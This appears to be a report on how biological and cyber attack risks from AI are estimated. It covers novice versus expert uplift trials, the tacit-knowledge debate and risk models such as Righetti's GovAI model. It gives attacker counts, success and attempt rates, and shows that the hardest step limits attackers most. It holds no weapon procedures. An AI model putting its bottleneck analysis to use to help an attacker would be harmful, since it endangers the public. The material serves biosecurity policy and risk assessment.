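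The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they had the chance. Among the roughly 300 million people in the United States, that would be 300 people, nearly all of them novices. Among the roughly 200,000 with a doctorate in biology, it would be 0.2 people, so probably none. Experts would need a success rate 1,500 times as high as novices' to pose the same danger as a group. If each willing person tried once, and one in ten experts and one in 10,000 novices succeeded, the experts would add 0.02 expected successes and the novices 0.03.

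This argument assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want mass death. The case of Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, is too little evidence to test that assumption. If 10,000 Americans earned biology doctorates each year for 25 years, on top of an initial 200,000, then at a rate of one in a million the expected number of willing experts would be 0.45. The chance of at least one would be about 36 percent, so one such case would not be very surprising even if the assumption were true.

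The critics' answer concerns timing and is strongest for people between the two extremes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) cite an official estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. Twenty years at that rate would produce about 2.6 million graduates. If one in a million were willing to attack, that would be 2.6 people. If one in 100 of those people would succeed without AI, they would add 0.026 expected successes, about as much as either of the other groups.

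| Group | Willing people | Successes without AI | AI helps graduates only | AI helps novices too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Biology graduates | 2.6 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Everyone else | about 300 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Total | about 300 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.15 |

In the fourth column, AI raises the graduates' success rate from 1 to 5 percent, and the total more than doubles. A trial with novices at that point would find no uplift. In the last column, AI also raises the novices' success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and the total is about 17 times that in the fourth column. The success rates are invented, but they illustrate how both sides can be right. Trials with trained people give the earlier warning, while help for novices could cause the larger increase.

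The table counts successes regardless of how many people they kill. If a successful expert killed ten times as many people as a successful novice, then without AI the experts in the table would account for nearly seven times as many expected deaths as the novices.

It is unclear how much earlier the warning from trained people would come, and the gap may be shrinking, since 2026 models handle vague questions better than the models whose mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues traced. If models keep getting better at inferring what a confused user needs, novices will depend less on knowing what to ask, and their gains may follow those of trained people more closely.

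### Studying people with training

If testing trained people gives earlier warning, researchers should do it more often, but trained people are harder to study than novices. There are few of them, their time is expensive, and their skills vary far more. Two novices who have each spent less than two weeks in a laboratory are fairly interchangeable. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, but the gap in skill between them may be larger than any improvement from AI. Cost limits studies in other fields too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

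The more people's scores vary, the more participants a trial needs. For a standard two-group trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and AI adds 10 points, a trial needs about 128 people, 64 in each group, to detect the difference. Few trials of trained biologists have come close to that size.

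A crossover design needs far fewer experts than a comparison of separate groups. Each expert does one task with only the internet and another, equally hard, with AI, and the researcher compares the two scores. A professor's advantage over a younger researcher no longer matters, because each is compared with themselves. If the correlation between experts' scores on the two tasks is 0.8, about 15 experts would be enough to detect a 10-point effect.

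Testing each person both with and without AI creates problems of its own. People may do better on the second task because they have warmed up, or worse because they are tired, so half should start with AI and half without. Those who start with AI can still use techniques they learned from the model when they do the second task without it. Writing two equally hard tasks is also difficult, and if each takes weeks in a laboratory, few experts will have time for both.

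The revision stage in Amazon's trial was a simpler crossover, because everyone worked without the model first. Gupta and colleagues did not have anyone revise a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from more time and a second look. Amazon's two-part test guards against counting that improvement as uplift.

Another remedy is to stratify participants by degree and years of experience, then randomly assign people within each level. Researchers can combine this with a crossover. Stratifying keeps one group from ending up with most of the professors by chance, and it gives a separate estimate for each level that has enough people. It could show, for example, whether AI helps a recent biology graduate more than a working virologist. The strata in the Active Site trial were instead morning and afternoon sessions, which the researchers needed in order to share out laboratory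 space.

### From a sample to other people and later years

Paskov and colleagues interviewed the 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Fourteen worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, so the interviews offer little evidence about how companies choose participants for their own trials. Practitioners were concerned that researchers sometimes pick a narrower group of participants because its scores vary less or because fewer will drop out, which makes the study easier to run but less representative. Paskov and colleagues warn that if researchers don't explain such choices clearly, policymakers may draw overconfident conclusions about people the study never included.

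One practitioner said that trials often blur the difference between how well people use today's model now and how well they will use it after several years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. Estimating that means guessing how quickly people will improve. Another practitioner pointed out that even repeating a trial with the same people six months later would not give a clean comparison, because they would have become more familiar with AI.

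Researchers also can't easily rerun a trial when a new model comes out. They can give the same test questions to the next model at little cost, but a trial needs new volunteers. Companies may therefore compare a new model only with its recent predecessors or rivals, and one practitioner called this danger a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models makes users 1.3 times as successful as the one before, every comparison shows a modest gain, but users end up about 3.7 times as successful. A comparison like Reflection's, between Beam and a rival model, can't reveal this build-up.

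The practitioners also suggested that researchers measure participants' skill with AI before the trial, assign people at random within each skill level, and report results for each level separately. After a trial, researchers can reweight the results to match the population they care about. For example, if 80 percent of volunteers are science students, who gain 10 percentage points from AI, and 20 percent are other people, who gain 2 points, the average gain is 8.4 points. If only 30 percent of attackers have a science background, the reweighted gain is 4.4 points. Reweighting works only if the trial includes people of each relevant kind and researchers know what share of attackers each kind makes up. It cannot correct for a lack of conviction, secrecy or hostility if every volunteer lacks them.

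Another practitioner suggested studying staged product launches, in which some people get a new tool earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. This avoids recruitment and includes real users. But attackers are so rare that researchers would learn almost nothing about them directly. Researchers could still measure how much AI improves the ordinary laboratory work of people with different levels of training, which would help fill the gap between novice trials and expert trials.

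### Is lack of hands-on skill a strong barrier?

How much a novice trial should reassure anyone depends partly on how hard laboratory skills are to learn. Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience is weak protection, because "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Their estimates of how long it takes to learn them are:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
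| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills. They note that about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn basic techniques, but iGEM students have teammates and equipment, and they have no reason to hide their work. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that basic skills are enough, and publishing the details needed to check it would be dangerous.

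On the other side, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship, which builds the muscle and sense memory that delicate procedures need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and argues that no single person can hold all the know-how a weapon requires. Some of it belongs to individuals, some belongs to teams that have worked together, and some lies in how an organisation runs. Soviet planners sent a plant in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon, but production still took five years. The plant's staff needed visits from the weapon's designers and then three more years of adjustment to local conditions.

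That case involved trained staff and state money, so it is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough for industrial production. It is weaker evidence about a lone actor who wants a small amount, since many of the plant's difficulties came from its scale and its particular equipment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an attacker has to achieve. People who think a small, crude effort could be dangerous give more weight to how quickly people pick up basic skills, while those who think a weapon needs several stages of processing give more weight to teams and organisations.

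The two sides also disagree about whether experts could put their know-how into words. Götting suggested to Transformer that some of what people call tacit knowledge is many scattered facts, which humans can connect only through years of experience but a model can hold all at once. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side. But she argues that people are unaware of some of what they do, and that a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is right.

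The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive and growing, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task thought to depend on mentoring, which fits the view that people can learn basic skills quickly. But very few people completed the whole core sequence, which fits the view that combining skills is much harder. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about judging a model's answers, at least for 2025 models. More accurate models would leave novices with fewer errors to catch.

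If a few months of practice were enough to gain the necessary skills, far more people would have them than the 30,000 in the estimates that Peppin and colleagues cite. The number would be closer to the millions of people with biology degrees, or higher still, and access to materials would become the main barrier.

Turner says in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that laboratories run by AI agents can reduce the practical expertise their users need. One example is AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and they did not show that novices could do dangerous work. *Artificial intelligence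 and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

A trial could test the opposing claims about skill more directly by having novices practise harmless techniques for six months and then attempt a whole sequence of them, some alone and some in small teams. If Jia and colleagues are right, many of the novices working alone should manage the basic steps. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, most of them should still fail to combine the steps, and teams should do better.

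## How do risk models represent attackers of different skill?

Trials and attack records provide some of the numbers needed to compare the danger from novices with the danger from experts. A risk model combines these numbers with judgements about the missing ones to estimate how often a given kind of attack will happen. Modellers first have to decide how to divide attackers into groups, and the estimate depends a good deal on that decision.

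### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether biological attacks are likelier to come from the many people with few resources or the few with great resources. In their model, actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. To carry out an attack, an actor must complete a chain of N steps. The chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle of the range and is close to certainty for the strongest.

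If an actor has a chance p of passing each of N independent steps, the chance of finishing all of them is p^N. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of a longer chain. Its last three columns give the expected number of successes if every actor tried once.

| Actors | Number | Chance per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |
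| Middling | 1,000 | 50% | 250 | 31 | 1 |
| Strong | 10 | 95% | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The ten strong actors account for 86 percent of the successes when an attack takes ten steps, but the weak actors account for more than 97 percent when it takes two. Sandberg and Nelson found more generally that anyone who carried out an attack would probably be highly capable, but that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. An AI model that did some of the steps for its user would reduce the number left for the user.

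When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Suppose a beginner has a 90 percent chance of success at each of nine steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the tenth. Help that guarantees success at one of the easy steps raises the overall chance by about 11 percent, while help that guarantees success at the hard one raises it a thousandfold. If the hard step is hands-on lab work, an AI model that only explains papers barely changes the overall chance.

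Montague (2023) summarizes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that each disgruntled graduate student or hobbyist is a tiny threat, but that as a class they make up most of the danger. In the model, that is true only for attacks with few steps. Montague adds that Sandberg and Nelson themselves say one step much harder than the rest might overturn their view of who is most dangerous. The model's answer therefore depends on how many steps an attack has and how hard each one is. The model also places each actor on a single scale of power, so it can't represent someone like Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, who had doctoral-level training in viruses but could not grow bacteria.

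### Three groups and six inputs

Righetti replaced the smooth scale of power with three groups sorted by education, and put numbers on each. His GovAI model covers only lone actors who make a contagious virus and cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It defines a lone actor as one to five people acting without direction from an organisation or a state, so Aum had too many members to qualify. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out organised groups, states and non-contagious weapons, so he suggests treating its totals as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

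The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people in a group who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
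- E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

A corresponds to the number of people in the basic risk formula, R to the attempt rate, and L, O and E together to the success rate. A, L, O and R differ by group, so the model adds up the three groups before applying E and D.

To estimate the number of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, Righetti started with about 2,600 American graduates a year. He multiplied by 16 for the working-age cohorts with relevant training, by 0.6 for the share who could afford equipment that might cost $10,000 to $100,000, and by 3.5 to extend the count to the world. The result was about 87,000, which he rounded to 100,000. After checking private estimates, he settled on 150,000, with a 90 percent interval of 40,000 to 400,000. Similar steps gave him an estimate of 20 million people with a bachelor's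 degree in a STEM subject.

The third group, "other actors", has 200 million people. Its starting point is assumed to be twice the number of Americans who earn any bachelor's degree each year. The model is based on the least evidence for this group, which may be the most common one among lone attackers. Righetti accepts that he could have sorted people by wealth or motivation instead, but he chose education because existing research and data use it.

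### How long people keep trying

The laboratory success rate depends on effort, since someone who works at a problem for a year is likelier to solve it than someone who gives up after six weeks. Righetti therefore estimated how quickly would-be attackers quit. Among people who put in at least one month, he assumed that about half persist for each doubling of effort. In symbols, with t in months:

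share still trying after t months ≈ 1 ÷ t

About 32 percent are still active after three months, 16 percent after six, 8 percent after a year and 4 percent after two years.

Righetti drew on several sources for the curve. The researcher Rose Hadshar read public accounts of bombings and biological plots and judged how long each had taken. Her cases suggest that 46 to 58 percent last three months and 5 to 45 percent last a year. A separate dataset on lone actors, mostly shooters and bombers, records what they did to prepare. About half did something as demanding as weapons training, and a quarter did something as demanding as raising money. Righetti also used a large survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), whose median answers were 35 percent at three months, 5 percent at a year and 1 percent at two years. As a check, he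 looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

His curve is much closer to the survey than to the case studies. That is sensible, because the public hears mostly about plotters who lasted long enough to do something, but it also means the curve is based more on opinion than on cases. He applied the same curve to all three groups, though people with doctorates might persist longer if they expect to succeed.

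The next step was to combine persistence with the chance of success at each level of effort. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. The rough calculation below counts people who stop before three months as failures.

| Effort before stopping | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution |
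|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total is close to the 1 percent Righetti adopted for STEM graduates. He calculates that people who persist for at least a year account for 63 percent of the successes, and those who persist for at least six months account for 85 percent. He concludes that AI would need to help novices a great deal within three to six months to raise the group's overall rate much, because most of them will have quit by then. Speed would matter as well as accuracy, since a model that cut a year's work to three months would raise the share of people willing to finish it from 8 to 32 percent, even if their patience stayed the same.

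For people with doctorates, he chose a success rate of 20 percent, with an interval of 5 to 50 percent. The evidence was mixed. In an earlier study, 12 experts had put the rate at 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled people and 0 to 5 percent for novices. The survey implied about 11 percent for people with doctorates. A third method used error rates from other technical work. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and each goes wrong 3 percent of the time, as in surgery, about 65 percent of attempts succeed, but other versions of this method gave far lower figures. For the other actors, he used 0.05 percent in the detailed estimate and 0.1 percent in the summary.

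When Righetti did this work, he knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts perform in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial he later helped design, 6.6 percent of the novices using only the internet completed the core tasks. That is higher than his 1 percent figure, but the trial supplied a laboratory and split the work into separate parts.

### Skill inside and outside the laboratory

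Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out that success in the laboratory and success outside it are related. Suppose 1,000 graduates try, ten of them manage the laboratory work, and 20 percent of graduates in general could handle the rest. If the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, two of the ten would succeed overall. But those ten are probably more careful and determined than the other 990, so perhaps five would. The model needs the second figure:

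P(both) = P(laboratory) × P(operations, given laboratory success)

Righetti made this adjustment by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. He also noted that the adjustment would be unnecessary if the ten had simply been lucky.

For people in general, he collected success rates from anything that seemed comparable. Four difficult operational tasks, each with a 30 percent failure rate taken from research on human error, give about a 24 percent chance of completing all four. The databases of chemical and biological plots gave roughly 20 percent. He treated plots against American presidents as a low extreme, since only two of the 32 known plots since the Second World War injured the target, and sophisticated robberies as a high extreme, since 18 of 23 succeeded. He settled on 65 percent for people with doctorates, who can give a plausible reason for what they buy, and 26 percent for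 the other two groups. His summary tables label these figures as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as success rates. The text also describes raising the novices' rate to 50 percent, but the tables keep it at 26.

AI weakens this link. If a model helps thousands of ordinary people complete the laboratory work, completing it is no longer a sign of unusual ability, and those who do should succeed less often outside the laboratory. In his AI scenario, Righetti assumed that help with operational planning would roughly offset this, so he left the success rates unchanged.

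### The published results

The attempt rates are the least certain inputs. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and found about two with a STEM degree in 30 years, or 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. For comparison, Americans try to assassinate a president at a rate of nearly 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Experts and superforecasters gave much higher estimates in the survey, up to 100 per million, but he put less weight on those because some seemed unreasonable. He settled on 0.3 per million for people with doctorates, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else.

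He gave a released virus a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, relying heavily on private conversations with experts. The death toll of 2.5 million comes from the history of natural pandemics.

The AI scenario has two conditions. In one randomised trial, AI would have to add ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can complete the laboratory work in three months. In another, graduates using AI would have to write attack plans that an expert panel scores at an average of seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in RAND's early study. In the Active Site trial, mid-2025 models fell far short of the first condition, even though the tasks were easier than the full sequence of laboratory work.

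The table lists the inputs for both cases. The last two rows are products of those inputs, using 0.05 percent for the other actors without AI.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Other actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
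| Attempts per million a year without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million a year with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Share of the risk without AI | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the risk with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% |

In the model, people with doctorates are less than a tenth of a percent of the population but account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, most of the risk comes from STEM graduates.

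In the published simulations, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent (interval 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 percent (0.15 to 13). The risk grows only sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because the newly capable are less inclined to try. Righetti also assumes that easier attacks attract more attempts. Without that assumption, the yearly chance would be nearer 0.7 percent.

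Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion. Righetti judges that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In another scenario, AI also helps find a more dangerous virus, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year even though the number of capable people stays the same.

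Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters then read a draft of his reasoning and gave their own estimates. The table compares the experts' median answers with his.

| | Righetti without AI | Righetti with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 | 75,000 | 350,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
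| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The experts started from a slightly higher risk but expected AI to triple it, not raise it sevenfold. Across all 11 reviewers, the yearly chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The superforecasters set attempt rates higher than he did, about three times as high for STEM graduates. Both panels gave the other actors a lower operational success rate, and both thought the chance of an epidemic should depend on who made the virus, whereas he used one figure for everyone. Individual reviewers disagreed far more than the medians suggest. For several inputs, one person's entire range lay above another's.

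### Do skilled people want to attack?

Righetti gave people with doctorates ten times the attempt rate of STEM graduates because the former are more aware that such a weapon is possible and more likely to think it would work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may instead be negatively correlated. Someone able to make a biological weapon today is probably a molecular biologist with a good career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, and those who do, like the Unabomber, become famous because they are so unusual. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

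The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. The rate of attempted biological attacks is the share of people who want to cause mass death multiplied by the share of those who would choose biology. Suppose that ten in a million ordinary people want to cause mass death and one in 1,000 of them would turn to biology. That gives 0.01 attempts per million people. If only three in a million biologists want to cause it but one in ten of them would turn to biology, the rate is 0.3 per million. The biologists would be less likely than ordinary people to want mass death but thirty times as likely to attempt a biological attack. Righetti uses these attempt rates for the two groups, but the breakdown into two factors is invented.

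On this reading, AI makes people without training more likely to try, since a loner who had never considered biology might consider it once a chatbot made it look achievable. Righetti's doubling of attempt rates is a mild version of this effect. If trained people are less likely to try than untrained ones, his baseline is too high and his estimate of the proportional increase from AI is too low.

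The evidence for either view is thin. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes Amodei accepting that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated. But most of them belonged to organisations, which choose among volunteers, and few had studied biology. The Ivins case alone cannot establish a rate.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his own argument, which is that most lone attackers are disturbed people who may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with AI guiding every step. Righetti's persistence curve quantifies this objection. Amodei thinks attackers' lack of patience is flimsy protection, because motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put in years of work.

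AI's effects on skill and on the attempt rate compound. Expected deaths in Righetti's model stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the laboratory success of STEM graduates, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000. Uplift studies measure AI's effect on skill but not on the attempt rate, so a risk estimate that relies on them alone could miss most of the increase.

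### Models of cyberattacks

Researchers have built similar models for cyberattacks, where there are far more incidents to learn from. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected economic damage per year in nine scenarios by multiplying four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. AI can raise any of the four. If each rose by 30 percent, the expected damage would nearly triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9).

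*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online guide to the method, explains why the method treats actors and attempts separately. AI may bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. New attackers are probably less skilled than existing ones, so ten practised gangs that double their attacks are likely to break into more companies than the same gangs joined by ten beginners.

Risk models represent attackers' skill through the choice of scenario. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from amateurs (OC1, for operational capacity) to the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions (OC5). Each scenario pairs a level with a type of attack, such as ransomware by an OC3 group or disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group. This avoids averaging amateurs with intelligence agencies. But assigning an attacker to one level is little help in modeling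 someone whom AI lifts from one level to the next, which is the case that worries people most.

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to scores on two sets of hacking tasks. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how many attackers there would be, or how often they would succeed, if a model could do tasks of a given difficulty. The experts then discussed their differences and estimated again. For the other scenarios, language models played the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

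Estimated risk was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates were significantly higher again for a model able to do every task in the two sets. No single factor drove the increase. AI did not consistently favour low-level or high-level attackers, which is a reason not to assume that it always helps beginners most, but this finding comes mainly from the language models' answers. In the one scenario where humans also gave estimates, the language models gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty, so the estimates for the other eight may be too low.

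The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts, and the damage than about the chance of success. Unlike a count of attackers, a probability can't exceed 100 percent. An uplift trial helps estimate the chance of success, so even a perfect one would not resolve the widest disagreements. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

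### The case against such numbers

The US government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment ranked biological agents by expected deaths. The National Academies reviewed it and observed that the numbers and rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps. Righetti acknowledges that analysts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different answers.

His model depends most on the attempt rate for people with doctorates, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. He puts that rate at 0.3 per million a year, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. With 150,000 such people, the central estimate implies one attempt worldwide every 22 years. No record could distinguish that from one every 220 years, the low end of the interval. The rates for the two larger groups imply that two to three people a year spend at least a month on an epidemic weapon.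 The database he consulted lists 13 people who pursued any biological agent between 1993 and 2024, so either most attempts leave no public trace or those rates are too high.

Events cannot soon show which estimate is right, either. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and 98.5 percent if it is 0.15 percent, so a quiet decade would barely favour one estimate over the other. Even forecasts that events could test may be too vague to score. Experts surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent, but whether one occurred depends on whether al-Qaeda's 2007 chemical attacks in Iraq count.

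The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they had read Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own. Respondents to the larger survey had not seen them, and their answers on laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude.

The headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulations. If the results are roughly log-normal, as the interval of 146 to 35,000 suggests, their average is about four times as high, near 8,000. "Expected deaths" usually means the average, so a company comparing the model's output with a fixed limit on harm could reach a different decision depending on which figure it used.

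An unquantified judgement is no safer, because a company that decides a model is too weak to matter has also made assumptions about who attacks and how often, without stating them. Writing them down lets critics say which one is wrong, as Righetti's reviewers did with the operational success of untrained people. Some results also depend on fewer assumptions than others. In Righetti's main scenario, the chance that a virus spreads and the number of people it would kill are the same with and without AI, so errors in them don't affect the sevenfold increase. The increase does depend on the success rates, the attempt rates and the number of people in each group.

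## How much do estimates change with the assumed mix of attackers?

Nobody knows the true mix of attackers, but an analyst can work out how much a wrong guess would matter. The three calculations below do this, and none comes from a published study. The first reweights results from RAND's cyber trial using invented shares of attackers. The second is an invented example about how widely skill varies. The third recombines the published inputs of the GovAI model.

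### Reweighting a trial

Reweighting a trial to match attackers means multiplying the effect in each skill group by that group's share of attackers and adding up the results:

effect among attackers = Σ (effect in the group × the group's share of attackers)

Post-stratification means reweighting each group's results to match an assumed mix of attackers. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) notes that this needs only summary figures for each group, so an outsider can do it from a published table.

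On the easiest chain of challenges in RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. A company that would strengthen its safeguards for an increase of 10 points or more would do so if it assumed all attackers were like the novices, but not if it assumed all were like the technical participants.

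| Novices among attackers | Technical people among attackers | Calculation | Effect among attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5 | 15.4 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 5 | 7.6 points |

The company strengthens its safeguards under the first mix but not under the second. The decision changes when novices make up about 38 percent of attackers. Two analysts could correctly analyze the same trial and give opposite advice, because the trial doesn't measure the mix of attackers.

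Reweighted estimates are also subject to the trial's uncertainty. If each group's effect has a margin of error of about 22 points, the 15.4-point estimate has a margin of about 18. Weighting the groups equally would give a margin of about 16, because uneven weights make the estimate depend mostly on fewer participants. One remedy is to estimate each small group's effect partly from the other groups' results, which helps only if the groups are reasonably alike.

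The formula works for gains in percentage points, but ratios need different weights. Suppose AI triples novices' success rate, from 1 to 3 percent, and multiplies trained people's rate by 1.1, from 40 to 44 percent. If half of attackers are novices, the overall rate rises from 20.5 to 23.5 percent, a ratio of 1.15. Averaging the two groups' ratios by their shares of attackers would give 2.05, which is far too high. The correct weights are each group's share of the successes without AI, and novices account for only 2.4 percent of those.

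### Groups that took no part

Reweighting can't estimate an effect for groups that weren't in the trial, and RAND designed its trial to study attackers below the level of expert hackers. If some real attackers are experts, the formula needs an effect for them that the trial didn't measure.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested the possible responses to this problem on data from a trial that compared two ways of inviting people to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. They deleted the women from the data and tried to estimate the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 percent of patients were women. They could check their estimates because the full trial had included women.

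An analyst in this position can limit the question to men, assume that men and women respond alike, or bring in outside information about women, with a range of plausible values. The third approach answered the original question accurately when the outside information was good, but the first two did not. Zivich and colleagues point out that the first two are special cases of the third, in which the analyst sets the adjustment for women to exactly zero. In the same way, an analyst who applies the results of a novice trial to all attackers assumes that experts respond as novices do, even if the analysis never mentions experts.

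When outside information is poor, the analyst can still check how much the missing group could change the estimate. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) proposes describing the people the study missed and then varying the assumptions about them. It applies this method to trials of treatments for opioid addiction.

The same approach works for RAND's trial. If attackers are 50 percent novices, 30 percent technical people and 20 percent experts, the first two groups contribute 10.5 points to the total. If AI raises experts' completion rate by anything from 0 to 30 points, the total is between 10.5 and 16.5 points, and the company would strengthen its safeguards at any value in that range. If attackers are instead 30 percent novices, 10 percent technical people and 60 percent experts, the total could be anywhere from 5.9 to 23.9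 points, and the trial's results aren't enough to decide whether to strengthen the safeguards.

### How widely skill varies

Sorting attackers into groups treats everyone in a group as alike. The alternative is to let skill vary continuously and assume that an attempt succeeds when the attacker's skill exceeds a threshold.

Suppose skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack needs a skill of 3. About 0.135 percent of people are above that level. If AI adds 0.5 to everyone's skill, the share rises to 0.62 percent. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a population whose skill varies more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

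| Standard deviation of skill | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per million people who try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 4.6 | about 4,900 |
| 1.2 | 0.62% | 1.86% | 3.0 | about 12,400 |

In the more varied population, AI causes a smaller proportional increase in the number of people who could succeed, but a larger absolute one. The proportional increase is smaller because more people there could already succeed without AI. The absolute increase is larger because more people are just short of the threshold, so more of them cross it with AI's help.

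Widening the spread by a fifth, without any AI, increases successes as much as the AI does in the first row of the table (0.62 percent in both cases). An analyst who is slightly wrong about the spread can therefore make an error as large as the AI's effect.

The example also assumes that AI helps everyone equally. Aguirre and colleagues mention a "skill-levelling" pattern from other studies, in which AI helps weaker people most. If the gain still averages 0.5 but shrinks steadily as skill rises, reaching zero at a skill of 3, the standard deviation falls to 0.83. The share above the threshold stays at 0.135 percent, so there are no extra successes. If the gain instead grows with skill, with the same average of 0.5, so that the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, the share reaches 1.86 percent, about 14 times where it started.

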